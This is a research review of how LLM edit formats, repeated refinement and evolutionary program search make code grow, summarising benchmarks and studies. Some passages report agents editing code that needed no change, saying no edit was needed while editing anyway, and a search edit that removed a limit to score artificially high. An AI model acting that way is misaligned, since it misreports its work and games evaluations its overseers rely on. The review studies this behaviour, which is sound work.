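The gap is much smaller if the agent can try again after an error message. If it gets one retry with the same odds as the first attempt, the deletion succeeds about 98% of the time and the guard almost always succeeds.

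Whole-file output reverses the incentive because the model has to write out every line it keeps. But it can also introduce errors in the rest of the file. At the same copying accuracy, the model would reproduce all 370 remaining lines exactly only 16% of the time. A misquoted search block causes an error, whereas a tool that simply overwrites the file accepts a version with a missing line. Adding the guard carries the same risk, because the model must copy all 400 original lines.

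These drawbacks influence a model's choice only if it has learned to avoid long or failed edits. Training on test-based rewards could teach it to do so. If a deletion fails to apply and the model does not retry, it gets no reward, so training might favour edits that quote less existing code. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why edits fail to apply

Failed edits are common in practice. Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains editors, reports in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* that about 13% of its search-and-replace edits failed. Its tools for reading and searching files failed less than 1% of the time.

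In 77% of the failures, the old text wasn't in the file. Sometimes the model had misquoted the code, but the file could also have changed since the model read it. Claude often put spaces on blank lines, and the editor removed them when it saved the file. Claude's next edit quoted the lines with the spaces, so it didn't match the file. Sweep fixed this by removing the spaces from both the new code and the model's record of what it had written, and failures fell to 8%.

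Long deletions probably failed more often, because a 30-line quotation is more likely than a three-line one to contain an altered blank line. Sweep doesn't report failure rates by quotation length.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found more "string not found" errors in tasks that agents didn't resolve, and more editing failures in weaker models. Harder tasks could explain part of the first pattern. The study includes OpenHands, the scaffold used for most of the Guard-and-Go data, so having to quote old code could have affected all five of those models. The agents' logs might show whether a model switches to a guard after a deletion fails, but no study seems to have looked.

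Short quotations are more likely to match several places, a problem the 98.5% figure does not account for. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known edits into search-and-replace blocks automatically, so there were no copying mistakes. Eleven still failed, all because the search text appeared more than once. The unified diffs all worked because they also contained correct line numbers.

When a model gives the wrong location for an edit, formats that use line numbers are much less safe than formats that locate code by its content. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) took valid edits and corrupted only the part that specifies the location. With line numbers, 99% of the corrupted edits were applied in the wrong place without an error, compared with about 2% for content-based formats, even when the tool accepted approximate matches. However, the rate for one content-based format rose from 2.3% for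 single edits to 39% for edits in several places, where each piece had less text to identify it. A line-numbered command is the shortest way to delete 30 lines, but if the numbers are wrong, it can easily delete other code without an error.

Some tools avoid both quotations and line numbers. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lets agents select part of the syntax tree, such as a function, by name. A tool like this could let an agent delete a long function just by naming it, although the edit fails if no part of the tree has that name.

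### Which format works best?

The effect of the edit format has changed as models have improved. Some of the earliest comparisons come from Aider, a coding assistant. In *GPT code editing benchmarks*, its developer tested several formats on Python exercises and found whole-file output the most reliable for every GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 model. A later Aider post reports that GPT-3.5 couldn't use diffs at all and that Claude 3 Sonnet worked reliably only with whole files, while the larger Claude 3 Opus did best with search-and-replace.

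The most relevant result for restructuring is in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post about "lazy" edits, in which the model writes a comment in place of code it should have written out. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% with search-and-replace to 61% with unified diffs, and the number of tasks with such comments fell from 12 to four.

In Aider's refactoring test, described in *refactor benchmark*, the model must move a method out of a class into a separate function. The test checks that the new function is about as long as the old method and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount, so a model that copies the method but leaves the original in place fails. A format can therefore affect whether a model completes a restructuring it was told to do. The test doesn't show whether the model would have chosen to restructure, and GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations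 old.

Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, isolate the format more carefully. They took 1,000 real edits and gave models both the old and the new code, so that the models only had to express the difference. The table shows how often the edit produced exactly the right code when applied, ignoring blank lines:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
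| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

Search-and-replace worked better for all the larger models. Small format changes also had large effects. When Glukhov and colleagues replaced the plus and minus signs in unified diffs with the words ADD and DEL, GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 82% to 66%.

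With search-and-replace, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.95 on added lines and 0.90 on deleted lines, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the format makes deletion harder. The model produced the right code in 94% of its edits. If all of those edits had scored perfectly on deleted lines, the average would be at least 0.94. So some correct edits must have lost marks, probably because the model quoted unchanged lines to locate the edit and the scoring counted them as deleted.

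Diff-XYZ can't show which kind of edit a model prefers, because it gives the model the new code. Also, only 2.2% of its edits just delete lines, compared with 16.3% that just add them.

Comparisons from 2026 also favour search-and-replace over unified diffs. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* found that a format resembling unified diffs was much less accurate than search-and-replace, and attributed this to the unchanged context lines. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, whole files scored 67.6 on one benchmark, search-and-replace 65.8 and unified diffs 64.0.

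Edit formats saved few or no tokens on another benchmark in *Cascaded Code Editing*, where models wrote 357,100 tokens with whole files, 352,500 with search-and-replace and 381,200 with unified diffs. The shorter formats also had to quote the old code, which offset most or all of the savings. The files were probably short, since Aider's *Editing format* says that whole-file output uses many tokens and limits the size of file a model can edit.

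A newer format gives each line a short code calculated from its content, so the model can refer to a line without quoting it. If the file has changed, the codes no longer match and the tool rejects the edit. *Hashline Edit Format* summarises Can Bölük's February 2026 benchmark of 16 models, in which Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with a patch format and 68.3% with these codes. The tasks were to reverse tiny changes, such as a swapped operator or a renamed variable, so they don't test whether the format encourages models to delete larger blocks.

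### Search-and-replace edits don't always make programs grow

If the need to quote old code strongly discouraged large changes, search-and-replace edits should be mostly small additions. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, found something quite different in evolutionary program search. They analysed edits by Qwen3-Coder-30B on three mathematical problems, with three runs of each:

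| Result | Packing circles | Placing points | Autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in program length | +15 lines | +4 lines | +16 lines |
| Accepted edits that shrank the program or kept its size | 35.6% | 45.2% | 37.1% |
| Edits that spanned more than 80% of the parent program | 93.1% | 93.8% | 86.1% |
| Edits that touched fewer than 15 lines | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Most accepted edits still made the program longer, but over a third didn't. The model usually replaced nearly the whole program, so the format didn't confine it to small patches. However, Assumpção and colleagues caution that such a rewrite may keep the same algorithm.

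These edits also suggest that the copying rate in the earlier illustration is too low. The median program in each search had between 146 and 186 lines, so an edit that spanned 80% of a typical program had to replace about 120 lines or more. At a rate of 0.995 per line, a 120-line quotation would match only 55% of the time, but at least 91.5% of edits applied. If every edit quoted 120 lines, that success rate would imply a copying rate high enough for a 30-line deletion to apply about 98% of the time on the first attempt. This estimate is rough because it assumes the tool required exact matches.

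Every run used search-and-replace, so the results don't show what the model would have done with another format. The model also rewrote most of the program each time, so the results are weak evidence about short edits to a large project, where quoting most of the code would be impractical.

Output can also grow when models write complete functions instead of diffs. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), who use this format in *X-evolve*, note that encouraging detailed descriptions often makes outputs progressively longer, so they tell the model to write no comments.

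### Models also keep code when deletion should be cheaper

CanItDelete, the deletion-only benchmark, could also test whether having to quote code makes models avoid deleting it. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't state which format the tested models used, but it was probably the whole file, because the related training examples, which the researchers judged by the same criteria, required a model to return the complete edited file.

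If models had to return the whole file, the median task required about 1,517 lines of output, and keeping the 34 unwanted lines would have made the answer longer. Models still left some of the target code in place in most of their failures. The extra output needed to quote deleted code can't explain those failures, because a whole-file answer doesn't quote any. Whole-file output might explain some of the over-deletion, since a model can accidentally drop a line while reproducing such a long file.

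If the models did use search-and-replace, they had to quote 34 lines, usually in four places, and the format could have contributed to the incomplete deletions. Rerunning the benchmark in both formats would show whether the format mattered, but only for deletions that the model is told to make.

To test whether the format affects a model's choice of edit, researchers would have to give the same model the same bug reports in the same scaffold and change only the editing tool. One version could require the model to quote every line it deletes, while the other lets it mark just the start and end of a block. If Guard-and-Go patches were much rarer with the second version, the quoting requirement would be a likely cause. Aider, Diff-XYZ and the 2026 comparisons measure whether edits work, not which kind of edit the model chooses. EvoTrace includes search runs with and without diffs, but the programs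 in those runs evolve towards a score, so the runs can't replace a test on ordinary bug fixes.

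## Does code keep growing when a model refines it again and again?

Code usually grows when a model edits it repeatedly, though not in every round. In one large experiment, the growth had nearly stopped by the fifth round. Growth depends largely on what the model is asked to do. A new feature normally needs new code, but a request to improve finished code has no clear stopping point, and agents rarely decline it.

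### How a small imbalance compounds

Suppose that in every round a model adds 12 lines for each 100 in the program and deletes 5. The program then grows by 7% per round, and after ten rounds its size has multiplied by

1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97

A 1,000-line program has now grown to about 1,970 lines, although no single patch looked excessive. If the deletions fall at random, about 600 of the original lines remain and the model has written the other 1,370. If each patch had deleted 9 lines per 100 instead of 5, the program would have grown by only 34%.

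The calculation assumes that additions grow in proportion to the program's size. If the model instead adds a net 70 lines every round, the program ends at 1,700 lines. If the model makes fewer changes each round, growth levels off.

A program can also grow on average without growing in every round. For example, a program that grows by 20% in odd rounds and shrinks by 4.6% in even ones is 1.97 times its original length after ten rounds.

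### When every round brings new requirements

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 36 programs in stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per program and 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation.

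One of the programs searches source code. It handles only Python files at first, then must also handle JavaScript and C++, later gains search patterns and automatic fixes, and finally must support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python-specific logic into the first version must either restructure it or add a special case for each new language.

A program that gains features should get longer, so Orlanski and colleagues measure proportions instead of size. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f has a mass

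mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

In a program with ten functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 5, every function has a mass of 5 × √16 = 20, and erosion is zero. A new feature needs seven more branches. If the agent puts them all into one existing function, that function grows to 36 lines and a complexity of 12. Its mass becomes 12 × √36 = 72, and erosion rises to 72/252, or 29%. If the agent instead writes two new 16-line functions with complexities of 4 and 5, erosion stays at zero, even though the program ends up 12 lines longer than it would with the single larger function.

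Across the 15 models tested, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the extra verbosity came from duplicated structure, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

One function shows how this happens. Claude Opus 4.7 built a program called `forge` over eight checkpoints, and its `main()` function, which reads the user's command, grew from 38 lines to 240. The function's complexity rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92, so its mass went from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop that has two branches for each of seven options. In simplified form, the branches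 for one option look like this:

```python
elif word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.split("=", 1)[1]
    i += 1
```

The standard tool already accepts both ways of writing an option, and a single helper function could have handled all seven kinds of resource. Some of the growth was legitimate, since the first version managed only one kind. Replacing the standard tool was also a restructuring edit, so bloat can come from bad restructuring as well as from adding code.

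Erosion and verbosity don't completely separate new requirements from poor structure, because almost any program gets more complicated as it gains features. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| Measure | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
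| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Verbosity therefore commonly rises in human projects too, and the agents stand out more for rising erosion. Erosion also rose faster in the agents' code, by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.5 points between sampled commits in the GitHub projects. But a checkpoint and the gap between two sampled commits are different amounts of work, and the agents always started with no existing code. Some human duplication is deliberate. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps separate files for each family of models, and its verbosity is 0.45, slightly above the agents' average.

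### Ten requests to refactor, with no new requirement

Code growth is harder to justify when nobody has asked for anything new. Jiang and colleagues ran a ten-round refactoring experiment on 50 reference solutions to algorithm problems and ten highly graded student projects, all in Java and chosen to leave little to improve. A simulated user, instructed not to say what to change, where or why, asked five models to keep refactoring. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

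The table shows averages per program for three of the models on the algorithm problems. It gives line counts as multiples of the original program's length.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes and methods added | 42.1 | 16.9 | 47.9 |
| Classes and methods deleted | 6.6 | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| The agent's own additions that it later deleted | 3.7 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
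| First turn without an edit | 3.2 | About 5 | Never stopped |
| Lines changed up to that turn | 9.4× | 8.2× | 31.0× |
| Lines changed after it | 6.7× | 1.4× | None |

Opus 4.8 stopped editing first but started again when the user kept asking. Over all ten turns, it changed about 16 times the original number of lines, compared with about 10 times for GPT-5.5, which usually stopped much later.

These multiples measure changes, not program size. A turn that rewrites every line without changing the program's length counts as 2× (one deletion and one addition per line), so ten such turns would give 20×. To reach 31×, GPT-5.4's programs must have grown, averaging at least 1.5 times their original length over the ten turns, assuming that the counts treat comments and blank lines alike.

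More methods don't necessarily mean more logic, though. The agents extracted part of a function into a new one more often than they did the reverse, called inlining. GPT-5.5 made 8.0 extractions and 0.3 inlinings per algorithm program. Even the most balanced result, Sonnet 4.6 on the student projects, was 3.5 extractions to 1.5 inlinings. Splitting a long function restructures the code and often improves it.

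Most of the improvement came in the first turn. Complexity, code smells and the estimated effort needed to clean up the code fell sharply in that turn and barely changed over the next nine. Coupling, which measures how much classes depend on one another, kept rising, so in that respect the code got worse.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the user in this experiment demanding, and they describe the setup as a worst case. An agent that keeps editing because the user keeps asking is arguably following instructions. The pattern held under some changes to the setup. A simulated expert who gave concrete directions caused more churn than the novice, and GPT-5.5 made substantial edits at every level of reasoning effort. But Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the programs still worked after the refactoring.

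They also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn as saying that no change was needed. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement. The figure is unreliable because the statements were identified by keyword search. When a flagged turn contains an edit, the agent may have contradicted itself, or the search may have matched an ordinary message. The search's published precision of 72% comes from counting all such turns as false matches.

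### Editing code that needs no edit

Giving an agent a report of a bug that has already been fixed is a clearer test of unneeded editing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the developer patch to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then gave agents the original issues. The agents should have left the code alone, though they could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. Across five models, the agents changed the code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases.

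The instructions made a large difference to how often two of the models did this:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

When given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 made unneeded edits in 70 of the 200 tasks. It had explicitly acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in about 18 of those 70, so failing to notice was the more common problem. This count is approximate because a language model labelled the logs. By the same labels, 87% of the 70 runs included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, and 47% included a change that didn't affect what the program does.

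However, recognising that the bug was gone did not always stop Sonnet from editing the code. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of tasks but still edited the code in 34.5%. When also given the option to report that the bug was gone, it recognised this about as often (81.0%) but edited much less.

The option to report that the bug was gone also made agents too passive. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty patch to 150 tasks, so every task still needed a fix. Sonnet changed the code in 29.3% of the tasks when given only the issue, and in 18.7% when also given that option.

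The experiment shows that agents often change code just because somebody asked them to fix it, which could keep repeated refinement going after the useful work is done. It doesn't measure whether the unneeded edits made the programs longer, and some may have removed code.

### Growth can level off or run away

In an experiment with a single model, growth slowed quickly. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 five times in a row to make 230 short Java files more readable. The average file grew from under 60 lines of code to about 73, and from 3.1 methods to about 6. Most of the changes came early. The model left 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round, and 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four.

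The wording of the request also affected growth. When Peitek and colleagues asked for better readability "especially with respect to identifier naming", the files stayed about the same size. But the model kept renaming identifiers, which still affected about 20% of lines in the later rounds.

In other conditions, code grows to many times its original length. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had models solve 50 data-science coding problems and then revise each answer eleven times. With vague requests such as "improve it", Claude Sonnet 4's code grew more than 40-fold, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, grew 34-fold. If the growth was even, each round made the code nearly 40% longer. The share of correct answers often fell to almost zero by the fourth turn.

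This stress test differed from normal use. After the first turn, the model's input contained only its latest answer and the request to improve it, so it could not check its additions against the original problem. The first answers were probably short, so even a 40-fold increase may have produced programs of moderate length.

GPT-5.1 also saw only the current version of each file, so a lack of history can't explain why growth levelled off in only one experiment. A request for readability may set a clearer limit than "improve it", since extra features don't make code easier to read. The experiments also used different models and starting code, so this explanation is tentative.

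### Is the growth monotonic?

Code does not always keep growing. Erosion did not rise in 23% of the SlopCodeBench runs, and where it rose between the first and last checkpoints, it may have fallen at times in between. GPT-5.4's code improved on average over the course of a project when its prompt listed bad habits to avoid, but such prompts usually made agents' initial code better without slowing its decline.

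Whether a program shrank can also depend on how size is measured. In the experiment by Peitek and colleagues, one file went from 95 total lines to 82 and then to 90 over two rounds, while its lines of code rose from 41 to 42 and then to 47. The file ended up shorter because the model had removed comments and blank lines.

In other runs, agents deleted some of their own additions or restored code they had deleted. For each algorithm program, GPT-5.4 mini restored an average of 1.3 classes and methods that it had deleted earlier. Such edits can leave a program about the same size but still give reviewers many changes to read. Selecting versions by score, as evolutionary program search does, could produce another pattern.

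### Why earlier additions tend to survive

Most of what the agents added stayed in the code. Jiang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 later deleted about 9% of the classes and methods it had added, Sonnet 4.6 about 14% and GPT-5.4 about 27%. These shares might have been higher with more turns, since the agents had few turns left in which to delete their latest additions.

A likely reason is that the model takes the existing code as given in each round. In SlopCodeBench, an agent at the sixth checkpoint sees the new specification and the current code, but not the first five specifications. If it finds an odd branch, it can't easily tell whether the branch serves an earlier requirement that hidden tests still check. The share of the program that agents changed at a checkpoint fell from 97.4% early in a project to 29.5% late in it. This fits the explanation, but the share could also fall because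 a new feature is a smaller part of a larger program.

The agents in the refactoring experiment kept their full conversation and still left most of their additions in place, so missing history can't be the whole explanation. Neither experiment included a step for checking whether code from an earlier round was still needed. An agent can satisfy a request for a feature or for more refactoring without looking for unneeded code.

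A general reminder to tidy up doesn't seem to be enough to maintain code quality. One of the SlopCodeBench prompts told agents to refactor their code at the end of every checkpoint, but the code's quality still declined over the course of a project.

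## Does evolutionary program search pile up code?

Evolutionary program search often makes programs longer, but usually by much less than in the worst cases of repeated refinement. In a dataset of 121 searches, the best program typically ended up a third longer than the starting program on mathematics tasks and about the same length on programming-contest tasks. Selecting programs by score can make them grow even if the model proposes as many deletions as additions, so growth during a search doesn't prove that the model prefers to add.

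### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses the same basic loop. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, divide the loop into five steps:

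1. Selection: the system picks a parent from a database of programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Context: it puts these programs into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. Mutation: the model writes a changed version of the parent, called the child.
4. Evaluation: the evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. Update: the system stores the child, which may later become a parent itself.

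FunSearch works best when the model can edit only a small part of the program. In one problem, the goal is to find the largest possible set of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. People wrote the part of the program that adds points one at a time, and the model rewrote only the function that decides which point to try next. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

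When FunSearch picks programs for the prompt, it favours shorter ones as well as higher-scoring ones, so even this early system somewhat discouraged long programs. Unlike repeated refinement, a search can also return to an earlier program. If a child is long and no better than its parent, the system can build on a different program.

### Why selecting by score favours additions

Suppose a program packs circles into a square, and a higher score means a better packing. A model adds a phase that shakes the finished layout and keeps the result only if it is better:

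```diff
 def pack(circles):
     layout = place_greedily(circles)
+    candidate = shake(layout)
+    if score(candidate) > score(layout):
+        layout = candidate
     return layout
```

As long as the program still finishes in time, this edit can't lower its score. Deleting the same lines later can't raise it, and will lower it wherever shaking helped. Selection based only on score can therefore favor adding the phase but not removing it.

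Replacing the core is riskier. Suppose the parent scores 2.55 after many rounds of tuning, and a new placement method scores 2.45 with untuned settings. Five more edits might raise the new method's score to 2.62, but the search would have to keep choosing it over higher-scoring parents until those edits were made.

The search can make a program grow steadily even when the model proposes as many additions as deletions. For example, a model might propose 50 additions and 50 deletions, each ten lines long, to a search that accepts any edit that doesn't lower the score. If 60% of the additions and 20% of the deletions meet that condition, the search accepts 30 additions and 10 deletions. Applied one after another, they make the program 200 lines longer.

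Edits that delete code can also score well, sometimes for the wrong reason. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that decide which stored information about a long prompt a language model should discard. One edit removed the code that limited how much the rule could keep. The rule then kept everything and got an artificially high score, until the researchers changed the evaluator to reject such output.

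### Bloat before language models

Researchers saw programs grow under selection long before language models could write code. Genetic programming, which usually represents programs as trees, changes programs at random and keeps the ones that score well. Mutation changes part of one program, while crossover swaps parts between two. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition of bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is the program's score.

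There are several explanations for bloat, which may all be partly right. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) and *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describe these four, among others:

- Long programs outnumber short ones. There are many more long ways than short ways to write a program with the same behaviour, so a search that drifts among equally good programs tends to reach longer ones.
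- Useless code protects useful code. If half of a program has no effect, a random change has a good chance of hitting that half and doing no harm. The program's offspring are then more likely to keep its score.
- Harmless removals tend to be small. Code with no effect usually sits near the ends of the tree's branches, in small pieces. Crossover can remove such a piece safely and put a much larger one in its place.
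- Selection discards very short programs. Crossover doesn't change the average size by itself, but it produces many programs that are too short to score well. Once selection removes them, the average rises.

Selection is important in all four. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites a 1994 study by Tackett in which average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and bloat didn't occur when the search ignored fitness completely. According to the paper, bloat makes a program harder to damage but also harder to improve.

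The second and third explanations depend on random cuts, so they probably matter less for a language model, which can read the code before changing it. The first explanation applies to any search that accepts edits that don't change the score.

### Penalising size

The simplest remedy is a limit on program size. Another, called lexicographic parsimony pressure, uses size only to break ties. If a 120-line program and a 200-line program both score 0.90, the search selects the shorter one, but a 400-line program that scores 0.91 beats both. Pareto parsimony pressure treats score and size as equal goals. It keeps the 120-line and 400-line programs, since neither is better in both score and size, and drops the 200-line one.

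Size penalties can also stop a search from finding a better program. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses an artificial problem in which the score rises only after the program has gained several extra elements. The first few don't change the score, so the penalty, which breaks ties in favour of smaller programs, selects against them. Without the penalty, the program can gain enough elements by chance to raise the score.

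Some searches with language models use the same remedies. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) puts a line limit in the prompt, but models don't always stay within it, so the system also selects programs by both score and code length.

A search can penalise the computation a program uses instead of its length. Lin and colleagues evolved programs that rank search results by calling a language model. When the score measured only ranking quality, the programs from their method used 71,800 tokens per query on average. When it also counted tokens, they used about 12,700, and the quality measure fell from 0.346 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the first programs used so many tokens partly because the score ignored token use. It doesn't show that the later programs were shorter, since a long program can use few tokens when it runs.

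### Random edits and model-written edits

Older search methods delete code because deletion is one of their built-in edits, while a search that uses a language model deletes code only if the model proposes it. *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on five Java projects. The classical tool copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements at random. The models suggested alternative versions of a block of code they were given.

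On average, 77% of the edits by GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the project's tests, compared with 12% of the random ones. The rates for two smaller models, Mistral and TinyDolphin, were 31% and 7%. The models produced fewer unique edits than the random method. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

In one of the search methods that Brownlee and colleagues used, each step is equally likely to add a new edit or remove an earlier one, so any past edit can be undone. The loop that Lin and colleagues describe has no step for removing edits, though the system can still choose an older program as a parent.

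The history of genetic programming shows that random deletion isn't enough to prevent bloat, but model-written edits don't always cause it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models change the same program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, regardless of what the program did. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid.

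To compare structures, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that leaves out details such as directions. For example, these two programs have the same skeleton:

```text
IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)
IF(IS_HAZARD(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, NO_OP)

Skeleton: IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)
```

In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 such chains with 50 different prompts. In 87% of the chains, it produced fewer than 20 skeletons, and the median was about 10. A classical method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 skeletons per chain.

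Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure growth, but their results rule out steady growth in most of the chains. A program that keeps gaining components must keep forming new skeletons, and these chains mostly returned to old ones. Some alternated between the same two programs. By contrast, the researchers had to limit the depth of the classical programs to keep unconstrained growth from inflating the comparison.

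The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and also on the model. A request for "a small mutation" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, while one for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225. The language has only a handful of commands, so models may behave differently in Python. Still, these results differ sharply from those of the prompts that made code grow many times over. A model asked to "improve" a program has a reason to add something, while a model asked to mutate it can replace one command with another, such as left with right.

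### What the edits in 121 searches did

The most detailed evidence from real searches comes from Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset. It contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The runs cover six mathematics tasks in Python, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

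Of the nine edit types in the dataset, hyperparameter tuning, which changes only numbers or settings, was the most common. But the edits most likely to raise the score were of other types:

| Edit type | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| External dependency | 104 | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | 464 | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | 1,075 | 1.55 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that a type of edit raises the score as often as other edits do. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.55 would mean that architectural changes raised it about 28% of the time.

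This is evidence against the idea that replacing the core is especially risky, but it doesn't refute that idea, because edits that succeed more often than others may still fail most of the time. The models may also have tried architectural changes mainly on weak parents, which are easier to improve. Most edits have several labels, so part of the gain may come from tuning done in the same edit.

Composition edits, which add a component and keep the existing ones, were 1.21 times as common among the edits that led to each run's final program as among all edits. Efficiency edits were 1.42 times as common there, and tuning edits 1.27 times. Pelleriti and colleagues don't list architectural change among the over-represented types. This fits the circle-packing example, in which added phases remain and new cores are often abandoned, though the excess for composition is modest.

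### Deleted lines that come back

In the median run, about 30% of the added lines had been deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five iterations before they returned. In one run, the model changed `cooling_rate = 0.99992` to `cooling_rate = 0.99988`. The original line came back four iterations later, disappeared again after another four, and returned five iterations after that.

Pelleriti and colleagues call these lines byte-identical to the deleted ones, but by the definition in their appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact copies must therefore be lower.

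The share of returning lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some increase would happen even if the model's behaviour stayed the same, because the list of deleted lines gets longer and a new line has more chances to match one.

These lines show that search wastes effort, but not that it piles up code, because replacing a line twice leaves the program the same length.

Whether the model writes diffs or whole programs seems to affect this kind of churn, though this evidence comes from a single contest problem. On that problem, lines that repeated a deleted line with different numbers made up 20% of the changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote diffs, but only 2% when it wrote out the whole program.

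### How much could tuning alone achieve?

If an early program with better settings scores as well as the final one, the code that the search added in between may have been unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this on programs from the middle of mathematics runs. They treat a program as a structure s with a set of numerical constants θ. The gap they want to measure is

Δ = f_evo − f_BO(s)

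Here f_evo is the best score of the whole search, and f_BO(s) is the best score that tuning θ can reach with s fixed. A large positive gap suggests that the search later found a better structure. A gap of zero or less means that tuning alone did at least as well.

The test has three steps:

1. A language model reads the program and suggests up to eight constants to tune, with a range for each.
2. A tool moves these constants into one block at the top of the program and leaves everything else alone.
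3. An optimiser tries 24 combinations. The first eight are random, and it chooses the other 16 based on the results so far, a method called Bayesian optimisation.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned scores of 15 of them with the best score from the run each program came from, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a search on a problem about placing points in a triangle had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

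The test suggests that the later iterations on these tasks often achieved nothing that 24 rounds of tuning couldn't. Any code those iterations added would meet the definition of bloat, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the growth came that late. The test doesn't show that structure is unimportant, because the programs came from the middle of a run and already included whatever structural changes the search had made by then.

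Poudel and colleagues describe a search whose final stage only tuned weights. Their discarding rule is a weighted sum of three signals, and the search changed the weights from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which raised the score from about 91.2 to 91.4. The researchers made the big structural change earlier. When the search stalled or its results failed to carry over to other settings, they changed the signals the program could use. None of the five original signals is in the final rule.

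### Small seeds grow, while large ones barely change

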